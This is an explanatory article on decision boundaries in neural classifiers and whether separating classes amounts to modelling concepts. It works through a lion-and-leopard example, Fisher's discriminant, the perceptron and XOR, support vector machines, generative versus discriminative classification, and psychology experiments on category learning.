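# Decision boundaries in neural classifiers, and whether separating classes amounts to modelling concepts

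## What a decision boundary is, and what it would take to model a concept

A neural classifier is a neural network that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class on a fixed list. This divides the space of all possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and the surfaces where two regions meet are the network's decision boundaries. Critics say that a network trained only to place these boundaries learns what distinguishes a lion from a leopard but not what either animal is. They say this explains why such networks confidently label images that show none of their classes, and why a change too slight for a person to see can turn a correct label into a wrong one. This criticism conflates a claim about what training requires with a claim about what trained networks contain. The first can be settled mathematically, using an example with two made-up cats, while the second has to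 be tested by experiment.

### Inputs, scores and boundaries

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers. Quanta Magazine's 2025 illustrated guide, *How Can AI ID a Cat?*, uses the example of a greyscale picture of 50 by 50 pixels. Each of the 2,500 pixels has a value between 0 and 1, so the picture is a single point in a space of 2,500 dimensions, called the *input space*. The guide starts with a simpler case, one artificial neuron that sorts points on a map into two territories. Adjustable weights set how much longitude and latitude each affect the neuron's output, which is nearly always close to 0 or close to 1. The border is the line where the output jumps from one to the other. Whenever the neuron puts a point whose territory is known on the wrong side, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly so that the line moves towards that point. Larger networks do the same with bent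 borders and many more coordinates.

The algorithm corrects mistakes on the examples supplied, so the boundary has to pass between the cats and the non-cats in the training set. It doesn't have to continue around the cats on a side where there were no examples. The guide therefore overstates the result when it describes the end of this process as finding the boundary around the region where cat pictures lie.

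A network with several classes puts out one number per class, the class's *score* or logit. Write fᵢ(x) for the score of class i on input x. The label is the class with the highest score, and the usual way to turn scores into probabilities is the softmax function:

pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σₖ exp(fₖ(x))

where the sum runs over all the classes. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the image shows. They also depend only on the differences between scores: take 50 away from every score and each probability stays where it was.

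All the inputs that get the same label make up a *decision region*. Between two regions lies the *decision boundary*, which Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, define for a pair of classes i and j as the set of inputs where their scores tie:

Bᵢⱼ = {x : fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x)}

With more than two classes, the formula must also require that i and j are the two highest-scoring classes at x. If jaguar and cheetah tie on a picture but leopard scores higher than both, the tie does not affect the classifier's output.

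The *margin* of an input is its distance from the nearest boundary, meaning the length of the smallest change δ that produces a tie:

d(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that fᵢ(x + δ) = fⱼ(x + δ)

Computing this minimum exactly is intractable for a deep network. Elsayed and colleagues therefore replace each score by its straight-line approximation near x, which gives

d(x) ≈ |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| / ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x)‖

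The numerator is the gap between the two scores, which a user sees as confidence. The denominator is the gap's slope, the rate at which it changes as the input moves. (If one measures δ by something other than straight-line distance, the norm in the denominator changes to match.) So a network can assign very high confidence to a picture very close to a boundary if the slope is large there. With two classes and a gap of 8, the softmax probability is 0.9997 whether the slope is 4, which puts the boundary 2 units away, or 400, which puts it 0.02 units away.

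The same boundary has a simpler form inside the network. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and the values at a late layer make up the *feature space*. In the usual arrangement, which *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also assumes, the last layer maps those values, h(x), to the scores with no further non-linear step. Each score is then a weighted sum, fᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ, and a tie between two classes means

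(wᵢ − wⱼ) · h + (bᵢ − bⱼ) = 0

which is the equation of a flat surface. However folded a boundary is among the pixels, it is flat among the last layer's features, because all the bending happens on the way from x to h(x). Distances differ accordingly. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) treats the margin in input space and the margin in a hidden layer as separate measurements, and a large value of one does not guarantee a large value of the other: two photographs can be a hair apart as pixels and far apart as features.

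### Two kinds of classifier

For Bishop and Lasserre (2007), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, the goal of classification, put in terms of probability, is to find p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x. A *discriminative classifier* learns p(y|x) and nothing more. In the lecture notes for Stanford University's machine-learning course CS229, where the task is to distinguish elephants from dogs, such an algorithm looks for a line with the elephants on one side and the dogs on the other, and then checks on which side a new animal falls. A *generative classifier* builds a model of what elephants look like and a separate model of what dogs look like, and compares the new animal with each. Formally it models p(x|y), the way the inputs of each class are distributed, along with p(y), how common each class is. The label probabilities then follow from Bayes' rule:

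p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(x) is how likely the input is overall, which is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over the classes. Ordinary neural classifiers are discriminative. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023), a philosopher's survey of what such networks learn, treats networks trained on labelled data as approximations of the best predictor derivable from p(y|x).

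We can derive p(y|x) from the full generative model, but, as Loog (2017) points out in *Supervised Classification*, we cannot recover the full model from p(y|x). Loog also argues that this need not matter for classification, which requires only p(y|x), and that a wrong assumption about how a class is distributed, elephants for example, can make a classifier worse when it didn't need the assumption at all. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022) adds that because a discriminative model learns only the boundaries between classes, its training examples have to be representative of those boundaries but not necessarily of the whole population.

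*Analysis of Diagnostics (Part I)* (2023), a mathematical treatment of diagnostic testing, argues that the distinction between discriminative and generative classifiers needs more nuance, because classification boundaries fix the relative probabilities of a measurement under the two classes. A discriminative classifier therefore carries some information about how elephants and dogs are distributed. It captures how many times more likely an animal's features are among elephants than among dogs, but not how likely those features are within either class.

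### Lions, leopards and a spotted sofa

Suppose that two numbers describe every animal. Let x₁ be its spottedness and x₂ its departure from a cat's body shape, with 0 for an ordinary cat. Lions scatter around the point (0, 0) and leopards around (4, 0). Both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a variance of 1 in each direction, and there are as many lions as leopards. The density of leopards at a point is then

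p(x|leopard) = (1/2π) exp(−½[(x₁ − 4)² + x₂²])

and the density of lions is the same with x₁ in place of x₁ − 4. Since the two species are equally common, Bayes' rule makes the odds of leopard against lion equal to the ratio of the densities, and the logarithm of those odds is

½[x₁² + x₂²] − ½[(x₁ − 4)² + x₂²] = 4x₁ − 8

The x₂ terms cancel because lions and leopards have the same body shape, so the classifier does not use body shape. The boundary is where the log-odds are zero, which is the straight line x₁ = 2, halfway between the species. The probability of leopard is 1/(1 + exp(8 − 4x₁)). The table gives the results for five points, with the density of leopards at each point as a fraction of its value at (4, 0).

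| Point | Log-odds for leopard | Probability of leopard | Relative density of leopards | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical lion (0, 0) | −8 | 0.0003 | e⁻⁸ | 2 |
| On the boundary (2, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | e⁻² | 0 |
| Typical leopard (4, 0) | 8 | 0.9997 | 1 | 2 |
| Spotted sofa (4, 10) | 8 | 0.9997 | e⁻⁵⁰ | 2 |
| Extremely spotted cat (10, 0) | 32 | 1 − 10⁻¹⁴ | e⁻¹⁸ | 8 |

The sofa is as spotted as a leopard but ten standard deviations away from the shape of a cat. The classifier gives it exactly the same probability of being a leopard as it gives a typical leopard, although the sofa's density under the leopard class is lower by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The margin doesn't distinguish them either, since both are 2 units from the line. The point at (10, 0) gets a higher leopard probability than any real leopard, although it lies six standard deviations from the centre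 of the leopard class, where the density is about 66 million times lower than at the centre. With a straight boundary, confidence grows with distance from the line, and most places far from the line are also far from any cat.

A generative classifier fitted to the same animals would also give the sofa 0.9997 if lion and leopard were its only options. The sofa's odd shape multiplies the density of both species by e⁻⁵⁰, and dividing by p(x) cancels this common factor. Unlike the discriminative classifier, however, the generative classifier also computes p(x), so its designer can add a rule to reject any input for which p(x) is very small.

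No one could reconstruct it from the classifier's weights either. If both species instead varied enormously in body shape, with a variance of 100 in x₂, the sofa's measurements would be one standard deviation from the average, like those of an ordinary leopard, but the log-odds would still be 4x₁ − 8. The classifier is therefore the same whether such an animal is almost impossible or common. The Stanford notes make the general point that the logistic formula above does not imply normal distributions. Normal distributions with a common spread always lead to it, but classes that follow a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts, lead to it too.

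The classifier was trained to tell which of the two cats an input is, given that it is one of them, and on that question it still makes no mistake about the sofa. Loog sets out the proof that choosing the class with the higher p(y|x) at every point gives the lowest possible error rate. In the example, about 2.3 percent of animals fall on the wrong side of x₁ = 2, and no rule that also used body shape could lower that. If an animal at (4, 10) turned up among lions and leopards, it would almost certainly be a severely deformed leopard. In practice none will turn up, which matters for networks with more irregular boundaries. Freiesleben notes that the data determine the best predictor only where inputs have a positive probability of occurring. Elsewhere a network has to extrapolate, and its design and training procedure determine its answer.

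Pattern recognition once allowed for inputs that belong to none of the known classes. The opening chapter of a Cambridge textbook, *introduction and examples*, describes a supervised system as one whose task is to assign new examples to the known classes "or say it is none of these". The standard softmax has no output for "none of these".

Adding classes is a partial remedy. If the classifier gets a third class, sofas, centred on (4, 10) with the same spread and the same numbers, the boundary between leopard and sofa runs along x₂ = 5. Body shape now affects the label, and the sofa is classified correctly. But a spotted dog at (4, 4) is still classified as a leopard with probability 0.9996, though leopards are about 3,000 times rarer there than at their centre. The new class closed one side of the leopard region, roughly halfway to the sofas, and left the others open. *Two perils of binary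 categorization*, an opinion piece on how to test animals for concepts, raises the same difficulty. It argues that most studies train too few concepts in parallel to support general claims about abstraction, and it demonstrates the problem with an off-the-shelf image classifier. A network with a thousand classes is in a better position than the one with two cats, but the arithmetic here doesn't show how much better.

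### The critique at full strength

Khurshudov (2015), in *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*, discusses image recognisers that took a photograph of such a sofa for a big cat. Jaguars, he explains, have large rosettes with a small spot inside, leopards have smaller rosettes, and cheetahs have plain spots. A classifier can therefore separate the three by their print, and information about jaws or paws would add little. A person who finds nothing digit-like in an image concludes that it shows no digit. A supervised classifier, Khurshudov writes, never does this, and puts the image into the closest category even if the likeness is negligible. He admits that he could not tell the three cats apart himself, yet he never took the sofa for any of them. It seems that the ability to tell classes apart and the knowledge of what belongs to them can each exist without the other.

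The strongest argument the mathematics allows is that training on labels rewards a network only for separating the listed classes. It gives the network no reason to use what the classes share, such as having a cat's body or being an animal. The network can use any feature that is enough to separate the classes, even one that has little to do with the animal. Freiesleben mentions that a network might tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. Away from the training examples, nothing fixes where the boundary lies, and the softmax can still give one class a probability near 1. More examples of the same kind will not help, because a network can classify every lion and leopard correctly and still have any of these faults. In *Adversarial Examples*, lecture slides from Northwestern University, Pardo and O’Reilly (2022) show the geometry on a toy problem of interlocking spirals. Their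 network labels every point correctly, but its decision surface looks nothing like the one a person might draw. They blame such surfaces for making networks brittle and easy to fool.

The arithmetic shows that a perfect discriminative classifier *need not* contain anything about what leopards have in common, but it does not show that trained networks lack this information. The example gave the classifier two ready-made features, whereas a network has to build its features from pixels, and the features that best separate a thousand classes may also describe those classes rather well. After reviewing the evidence on both sides, Freiesleben thinks it likely that networks learn some human concepts and some non-human ones.

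The arithmetic gives even less support to the critique's claim about tiny changes. In the example, a typical leopard has to move 2 units, half the distance to a typical lion, before its label flips, and a change that large would be visible. A tiny change can flip a confident label only where the scores are steep, as with the slope of 400, and nothing in the definition of a discriminative classifier makes them steep. Concluding that tiny changes can flip a classifier's confident labels because it only learned to separate classes therefore requires another premise, about the features that separate real images or about how networks learn them.

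### Four tests for modelling a concept

We can't say that a network fails to model a concept without some idea of what modelling one would involve, and philosophers and psychologists disagree about what a concept is. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, sorts theories of concepts into four families. The classical view identifies a concept with the properties that all and only its members share. Leopards are a hard case for this view because members of a biological species normally vary. Wittgenstein objected that games have no such properties in common. A modern example is football and Tetris, which need not resemble each other at all. A second family of theories therefore relies on similarity, either to a typical member or to remembered examples. A third describes a concept as a kind of function, and a fourth as whatever stays the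 same under certain transformations.

Freiesleben avoids the dispute by asking what having a concept enables someone to do. Someone who has learned a concept can decide fairly competently whether it applies to a given thing, and can use it in tasks they have not met before. He adds that learning comes in degrees. For example, a child may be able to add positive numbers but struggle with negative ones. Four working tests that take a similar approach make it possible to check the critics' claim, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

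A network that models leopards should reject anything that is not a leopard, including things unlike anything in its training set. A network that labels the sofa a leopard fails this test. Researchers can also test networks on images that belong to none of their classes. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) quotes a result from Nguyen and colleagues in which a network labelled white noise a lion with near certainty. High confidence on such images counts against the claim that a network models the concept, though a signal elsewhere in the network that separates them from real leopards would count in its favour, even if it doesn't show in the softmax output.

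The network should also rely on the features that make something a member of the category. Spots are a good clue to a leopard, but a black leopard whose spots hardly show is still a leopard, and the two-cat classifier would classify it as a lion. Experimenters test which features a network relies on by putting them in conflict, for instance by giving one animal's outline another animal's fur, or by moving an animal to a background where it never appears. Experiments on what a tiny adversarial change alters are also relevant to this test.

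Another criterion is whether the network still works in new settings, such as another country, another camera, or a drawing in place of a photograph. This is tested by measuring accuracy on images that differ systematically from the training set or have been deliberately altered. High accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network that relies on snow to identify wolves will do well wherever snow and wolves still occur together.

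The hardest requirement to check is that a network represent what the members of a class have in common, including what they share with the neighbouring class. Labels alone are not enough to tell whether a network meets it, as the cancelled x₂ shows. One approach is to build classifiers that model p(x|y) and see whether they avoid the failures of ordinary classifiers. Another is to look inside an ordinary network, using Freiesleben's two-part criterion. Part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active when instances of the concept appear, and if removing or altering it changes the role the concept plays in the predictions. The second condition excludes parts that respond to the concept but do not affect its role in the predictions. In the two-cat classifier, body shape fails this condition because its weight is zero.

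A model can pass one test and fail the others, and this is true of generative classifiers too. A generative classifier trained on photographs of leopards in forests would model the forest along with the leopard, and might well fail to recognise a leopard in a car park. It would have learned the distribution of leopard photographs, which is more than a boundary but is not the concept of a leopard. Freiesleben reports a related proposal by the philosopher Boge that networks develop "functional concept proxies", internal stand-ins that function like a concept in certain contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts. Such a proxy could pass the first three tests in every setting anyone had tried, and only the fourth might expose it.

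## Telling classes apart or describing them, in statistics and psychology before 2012

Statisticians built classifiers to separate classes long before anyone trained a neural network on photographs. They chose this approach because finding a boundary takes less data than describing the classes on either side. Before 2012, researchers mostly argued about whether it made classifiers less accurate. Psychologists ran experiments to test whether people who learn a category by sorting examples know less about it than people who learn it in another way.

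### Fisher's irises

Fisher (1936), in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems*, worked with four measurements of iris flowers, the length and width of the sepals and of the petals. He looked for the weighted sum

X = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + λ₃x₃ + λ₄x₄

that best tells one species from another. The best weights are those that make the difference between the two species' averages of X as large as possible relative to the standard deviation of X within a species. If m₁ and m₂ are the lists of average measurements for the two species, and S is the matrix of variances and covariances within a species, the answer is

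λ ∝ S⁻¹(m₁ − m₂)

A botanist can then assign a new plant by checking which side of a cut-off its X falls on. Edgar Anderson had measured fifty plants of each of three species, and Fisher demonstrated the method on two of them, *Iris setosa* and *Iris versicolor* (Andrews and Herzberg, 1985, which reprints the data). Fisher (1938) later wrote that such a function discriminates better than any other linear function between "any chosen classes". His examples were species, the two sexes, and plants with more or less desirable progeny. The method works equally well whether or not a biologist would call the classes kinds.

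In the two-cat example, the averages for lions and leopards differ by (4, 0) and the spread is the same in both directions, so Fisher's weights are proportional to (4, 0) and body shape again gets zero weight. If spottedness and body shape had correlation ρ within each species, the weights would be proportional to (1, −ρ). Body shape would then be used, but only to correct the measurement of spottedness. A property that two classes share can therefore help to separate them without the classifier testing whether a new object has it.

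Fisher's method does start from a description of each class, namely its averages and spread. The final formula keeps only the contrast between them.

### The perceptron and the XOR problem

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed the perceptron, an artificial neuron that finds a boundary without estimating anything about either class. Let each training example be a list of numbers x with a label y of +1 or −1. The perceptron predicts the sign of w · x, where w is its list of weights. (A constant 1 added to every x allows the boundary to lie away from the origin.) The weights start at zero, and the algorithm goes through the examples one at a time. If the prediction is right, nothing changes. If it is wrong, the new weights are

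w ← w + yx

Suppose that no example is longer than R, and that some weight vector u of length 1 classifies every example correctly with y(u · x) ≥ γ, so that γ measures the room between the classes. The perceptron then makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, however many examples it goes through and however many dimensions they have. The proof, which Albert Novikoff published in 1962, takes three steps:

1. Each mistake adds yx to w, which raises u · w by at least γ. After k mistakes, u · w is at least kγ.
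2. The same addition changes ‖w‖² by 2y(w · x) + ‖x‖². The first term is zero or negative, because the prediction was wrong, so the increase is at most R². After k mistakes, ‖w‖ is at most R√k.
3. As u has length 1, u · w cannot exceed ‖w‖. So kγ ≤ R√k, which gives k ≤ (R/γ)².

With R = 10 and γ = 1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes. It changes its weights only when it makes a mistake, so after the last one, training on ten thousand more ordinary leopards would not change them.

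The guarantee holds only if a straight boundary can separate the classes. The standard counterexample is the exclusive-or problem, XOR, in which an input belongs to class 1 if exactly one of its two coordinates is 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are in class 1, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) are in class 0. A linear rule with weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b would need b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 to get class 0 right, and w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 to get class 1 right. Adding the first pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, and adding the second pair gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so no such rule exists. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) made such limits widely known.

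A layer of neurons between input and output, known as a hidden layer, removes this limit. Write relu(z) for the function that leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into 0. The network

h = relu(x₁ + x₂) − 2 · relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

assigns class 1 whenever h is above 0.5. As x₁ + x₂ grows from 0, h rises to 1, turns round at x₁ + x₂ = 1 and falls again. It is above 0.5 exactly when x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the decision boundary consists of two parallel lines, with class 1 in the strip between them. All four training points come out right.

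The strip has no ends, and it contains the point (5, −4), which is more than five units from the nearest training point, although the training points form a square with sides of 1. The score at (5, −4) is 1, the same as at (1, 0). The hidden neurons also have the same values at both points, so neither a later layer nor a rule that uses those values to reject odd inputs could tell the points apart. A designer could have measured the spotted sofa's body shape, but here the first layer has discarded the information needed to notice that (5, −4) is unusual.

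Nor do the four training points force anyone to accept this strip. A second network,

g = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₂ − x₁)

with the same threshold of 0.5, also solves XOR. Its boundary is another pair of parallel lines, at right angles to the first pair, and class 1 lies outside them.

| Point | h | Label from h | g | Label from g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0), training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
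| (0, 1), training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1), training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 4) | −7 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (5, −4) | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1 |

The two networks disagree at (5, 4) and also at (0.5, 0.5), in the middle of the training points. Every training point is about 0.35 units from the boundary in both networks, so the margins give no reason to prefer either. Which one training produces depends on the network's design, its starting weights and the training algorithm. Researchers could train hidden layers routinely from 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which corrects hidden weights by working backwards from the error at the output.

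### Support vector machines and Vapnik's maxim

A perceptron stops at the first line that separates its examples, even if the line grazes one of them. In the 1990s Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues developed the support vector machine, which looks for the line with the widest empty band around it. If the labels are again +1 and −1, the method chooses w and b to

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every example i

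The band is 2/‖w‖ wide, so smaller weights make it wider. When no line separates the examples perfectly, the method allows violations but penalizes them. To draw curved boundaries, it replaces the dot product of two inputs with a function that measures their similarity. This is equivalent to drawing a flat boundary in a space with more coordinates.

If a line separates the examples, only those at the edges of the band, called the support vectors, affect the solution. Deleting all the other examples and training again would give the same boundary. Among lions and leopards, the support vectors would be the spottiest lions and the plainest leopards. A support vector machine therefore depends on the least typical members of each class, while a model of what leopards are usually like would depend mostly on the ordinary ones.

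Vapnik held as a principle that one should solve the classification problem directly and "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step" (quoted in Ng and Jordan, 2001, *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*). The more general problem here is to model p(x|y), the full distribution of each class. For example, there are 2²⁵⁰⁰ possible pictures of 50 by 50 black or white pixels, a number with 753 digits. A complete description of a class gives a probability for every one of them, whereas a straight boundary between two classes takes 2,501 numbers. No collection of photographs could be large enough to estimate all these probabilities, so anyone who models p(x|y) has to make simplifying assumptions and runs the risk Loog described, that the assumptions are wrong.

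### When a model of each class helps

By 2001 most researchers believed that discriminative classifiers were almost always better than generative ones. Ng and Jordan tested this belief on two methods that both draw a straight boundary but position it differently. Logistic regression, the discriminative method, fits p(y|x) directly. Naive Bayes, the generative method, estimates how often each feature occurs in each class and assumes that features are independent within a class. Under that assumption, only 5,001 numbers are needed to describe two classes of 2,500-pixel black-and-white pictures. But the assumption is usually false, since neighbouring pixels tend to match.

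Their first result is that, with unlimited training data, logistic regression has an error rate at least as low as that of naive Bayes. This is because, in the version of logistic regression they analyse, training looks for the linear boundary with the fewest errors, and the naive Bayes boundary is one of the candidates.

The second result is about how much data each method needs to get close to its own best error rate. With n features and m examples, the error of logistic regression exceeds its limit by at most the order of √((n/m) log(m/n)), so the number of examples has to grow in proportion to n. Naive Bayes may need only a number proportional to log n, which doubles when n rises from 100 to 10,000. It estimates about 2n frequencies, and the chance that any given estimate is off by more than a fixed amount shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, so a few more examples are enough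 to keep many more estimates accurate.

Accurate frequencies can still produce wrong labels, because the classifier adds up n terms, and small errors in all of them can flip the label of any input whose total is near zero. Ng and Jordan's theorem therefore bounds the extra error of naive Bayes by the share of inputs that its ideal version gets right only narrowly. This share is small if, for instance, a fixed fraction of the features differ between the classes and the independence assumption holds.

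Together, the two results imply that naive Bayes will be more accurate when there are few examples, and that logistic regression will catch up, and probably overtake it, as the number of examples grows. Ng and Jordan tested this on 15 public datasets, including handwritten digits, medical records and voting records, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits into training and test examples. The results mostly matched the prediction, but in a few cases logistic regression never caught up, which Ng and Jordan attributed to the datasets being too small.

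Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, were less convinced. They count six exceptions among the 15 datasets, and they doubt that we can learn much about generative classifiers in general from a comparison involving naive Bayes. When they repeated the experiments on the eight datasets with continuous measurements, they added a generative classifier that estimates how the features vary together instead of assuming independence, as naive Bayes does. It did better than logistic regression with few examples and about as well with many, even though statistical tests showed that most of the measurements did not follow the normal distributions it assumed. So the disadvantage of naive Bayes on large datasets seems to come from its independence assumption. Xue and Titterington conclude that no general rule exists for choosing between the two approaches,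 and that the choice depends on whether one has more confidence in one's model of p(y|x) or of the full distribution.

On this evidence, Vapnik's maxim is reasonable advice when labelled data is plentiful, but doubtful when it is scarce. However, all these comparisons counted errors on new examples of the same two classes, drawn from the same dataset. None included anything like the sofa, which belongs to neither class, so they could not have detected the fault that critics later complained of. A method could ignore what the classes have in common without making more errors, and so still come first.

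### Hinton's case for learning to generate first

Unlike Vapnik, Hinton concluded that a network should solve the harder problem first, and he titled a 2007 paper *To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images*. One argument for his view is that images carry far more information than labels. A label that picks one of ten digits carries at most log₂ 10 bits, or about 3.3, so a network with millions of weights gets much more guidance from learning to produce images than from learning to name them. The other argument is that the objects in front of a camera cause both the way a photograph looks and the label people choose for it. A network that has learned what produces images of a certain kind should therefore be able to learn their labels easily.

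Hinton's method trained a network one layer at a time without labels, with each layer learning to model the activity of the one below, and introduced the labels afterwards. In 2006 he, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh reported that a network of this type, which modelled digits and their labels together, misclassified 1.25 percent of a standard set of handwritten digits. The best support vector machine they cited for the same form of the task misclassified 1.4 percent. This small difference was enough to show that modelling the images need not reduce accuracy, and the method could also use unlabelled images, which were plentiful.

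Labelled images then became plentiful too. In 2012 Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever trained the network that won that year's ImageNet competition on about 1.2 million photographs labelled with a thousand classes. They left out the generative stage to simplify their experiments, though they wrote that they expected it would have helped. Most later work in image recognition also left it out, and the networks that critics later examined were trained on labels alone. Ng and Jordan's analysis gives reason to expect discriminative training to do well with that much data, although their theorem covers only straight boundaries.

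### How people sort things into categories

Psychologists have proposed several accounts of how people decide which category an object belongs to. On the prototype account, they compare it with an average or ideal member of each category. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, argued instead that people rely entirely on remembered examples: a new object brings similar ones to mind, and the category whose examples are more similar overall wins. In exemplar models of this kind, the probability of choosing category A is

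P(A|x) = (total similarity of x to remembered As) / (total similarity of x to all remembered examples)

F. Gregory Ashby and Ralph Gott proposed a third account in 1988, in which people divide the space of possible appearances with a decision bound and respond according to the side an object falls on. They designed an experiment to estimate each person's bound. Most participants gave the same answer nearly every time to objects at the same location in that space, and their bounds were close to the best possible. Participants could also use bounds that comparing distances to two prototypes would not produce.

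The accounts differ greatly in what a person has to remember, but we may not be able to tell them apart from sorting behaviour alone. Suppose someone remembers one ideal lion at (0, 0) and one ideal leopard at (4, 0), and that similarity falls off with distance d as exp(−½d²). The formula above then gives the sofa a probability of 0.9997 of being a leopard, as the two-cat classifier did. Dividing by total similarity cancels out how unlike both cats the sofa is, just as dividing by p(x) did for the generative classifier. Unlike someone who remembered only a bound, this person would still have the information needed to object that the sofa is neither.

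Straight boundaries do not limit people as they limit a perceptron. Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2019) point out that people can learn XOR categories, sometimes quite quickly. In a 1961 study, later revisited in *Comparing methods of category learning* (Morgan and Johansen, 2020), Roger Shepard and his colleagues took eight objects with three two-valued features, such as shape, colour and size, and compared the six basic ways of dividing them into two equal groups. People learned the XOR division more easily than one that a perceptron can learn, in which an object belongs to a group if it has at least two of three given feature values. Shepard's group explained this by the complexity of the rule a learner needs. Later experimenters have sometimes found the reverse when they used different instructions or objects.

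### Learning by sorting and learning by predicting

Outside the laboratory, people also use categories to make predictions, such as whether a cat will purr if they pet it. In *Category Learning by Inference and Classification*, Yamauchi and Markman (1998) compared learning categories through such predictions with learning them through classification. One group of participants saw an object with all its features, named its category and found out whether they were right. A second group saw the category's name and all the features but one, and predicted the missing feature. A third group alternated between the tasks. Based on two experiments and models fitted to the results, Yamauchi and Markman concluded that the two tasks require different strategies and that people form categories that suit the strategy they used.

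*The use of exemplar information in classification-based and inference-based category learning* (Yamauchi and Markman, 1996) describes an earlier pair of experiments that found a large difference between learning categories by sorting and learning them by prediction. When a feature such as a round head looked the same every time, 7 of 24 people who learned by sorting failed to learn the categories in the time allowed. When the feature came in four slightly different versions, 23 of 24 failed. More than 85 percent of the people who learned by prediction, or by a mixture of tasks, succeeded either way. Yamauchi and Markman took this to mean that people who sort store particular examples, while people who predict extract something more abstract.

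Chin-Parker and Ross came closest to the problem of the lion and the leopard in *Diagnosticity in Category Learning by Classification and Inference* (2002), and continued the comparison in *Diagnosticity and prototypicality in category learning* (2004). They invented species of bugs with five features, each of which had two possible values. An ideal "Deeger" was 11111 and an ideal "Lokad" was 00011. The first three features were diagnostic, meaning they helped tell the species apart. The last two were typical of both species and so useless for sorting, like the body shape that lions and leopards share. Each training bug differed from its species' ideal in one feature, so nobody saw an ideal bug during training, and every typical value, shared or not, appeared in four of the five examples of its species.

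In the second of their 2002 experiments, 48 students learned a pair of species, either by sorting complete bugs or by choosing the missing feature of a labelled bug. They continued until they got nine out of ten right. They then rated how typical various bugs were of a species, from 1 to 7. These are the average ratings.

| Diagnostic features present (of 3) | Shared features present (of 2) | Learned by sorting | Learned by predicting |
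|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.92 | 6.06 |
| 3 | 1 | 5.98 | 5.24 |
| 3 | 0 | 5.88 | 4.63 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.39 | 4.98 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.51 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.93 | 3.66 |

People who had learned by sorting rated a bug with neither shared feature about as good a Deeger as the ideal one (5.88 against 5.92), even though most of the Deegers they had studied had both features. People who had learned by predicting rated it lower, at 4.63 against 6.06 for the ideal bug. They also paid some attention to diagnostic features, though less than the sorters did.

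In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 40 students chose the more typical of two bugs. When the bugs matched the ideal equally well but one had more diagnostic features, sorters picked that one 79 percent of the time and predictors 56 percent, which is not reliably different from guessing. When the bug closer to the ideal had fewer diagnostic features, sorters chose it 35 percent of the time and predictors 57 percent. This difference in choices was not statistically significant at the usual threshold, but the difference in the confidence the students expressed was.

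*Acquiring complex concepts through classification versus observation* describes one explanation, which is that people trained by classification may ignore everything else once they have found the diagnostic elements, whereas people who only observe labelled examples keep learning about them. Similarly, a perceptron's weights stop changing once it makes no more mistakes. Love, Markman and Yamauchi (2000), in *Modeling Classification and Inference Learning*, reproduced both patterns with a single computer model, SUSTAIN, which formed different internal representations depending on the task it learned from.

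The comparison is flawed, however, because the missing feature in Chin-Parker and Ross's training always had the value typical of the species. The predictors therefore practised giving typical values, including those of the two shared features, on every trial, and would be expected to learn them. Sweller and Hayes, in *More than one kind of inference*, addressed this problem by comparing people who predicted only typical features with people who predicted both typical and atypical ones. Part of the apparent effect of predicting may come from which features the experimenter asks about.

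Morgan and Johansen doubt that the two tasks lead to different kinds of representation. They trained 120 students on four of Shepard's divisions, using drawings of rocket ships, and found that the tasks differed in which divisions were easier to learn. But students in both conditions mostly reported using rules, and their answers largely fitted those rules. On this view, predictors build their rules around the category's name because it is in front of them. Morgan and Johansen also caution that the objects in Shepard's original study are especially well suited to short verbal rules. Students who learned by sorting rocket ships did markedly worse on three of the four divisions than people in a standard replication that used objects like Shepard's.

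Despite these doubts, the bug experiments support one part of the critique of neural classifiers. Training that rewards only separation can leave learners indifferent to the features that members of a class usually share, as happened to university students who had seen those features repeatedly. It is too simple to say that people learn concepts and networks learn boundaries, since people who only practise sorting show some of the same narrowness. In ordinary life, they may avoid it because they also predict, explain and handle things. Khurshudov, who could not tell the three cats apart but never mistook the sofa for one of them, had presumably not learned about cats by sorting them.

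The experiments do not support the stronger claim that a sorter would accept anything spotted as a leopard, because the students rated only bugs and already knew what bugs were. They also learned only two species at a time, which Chin-Parker and Ross regard as a limitation because it encourages comparing them.

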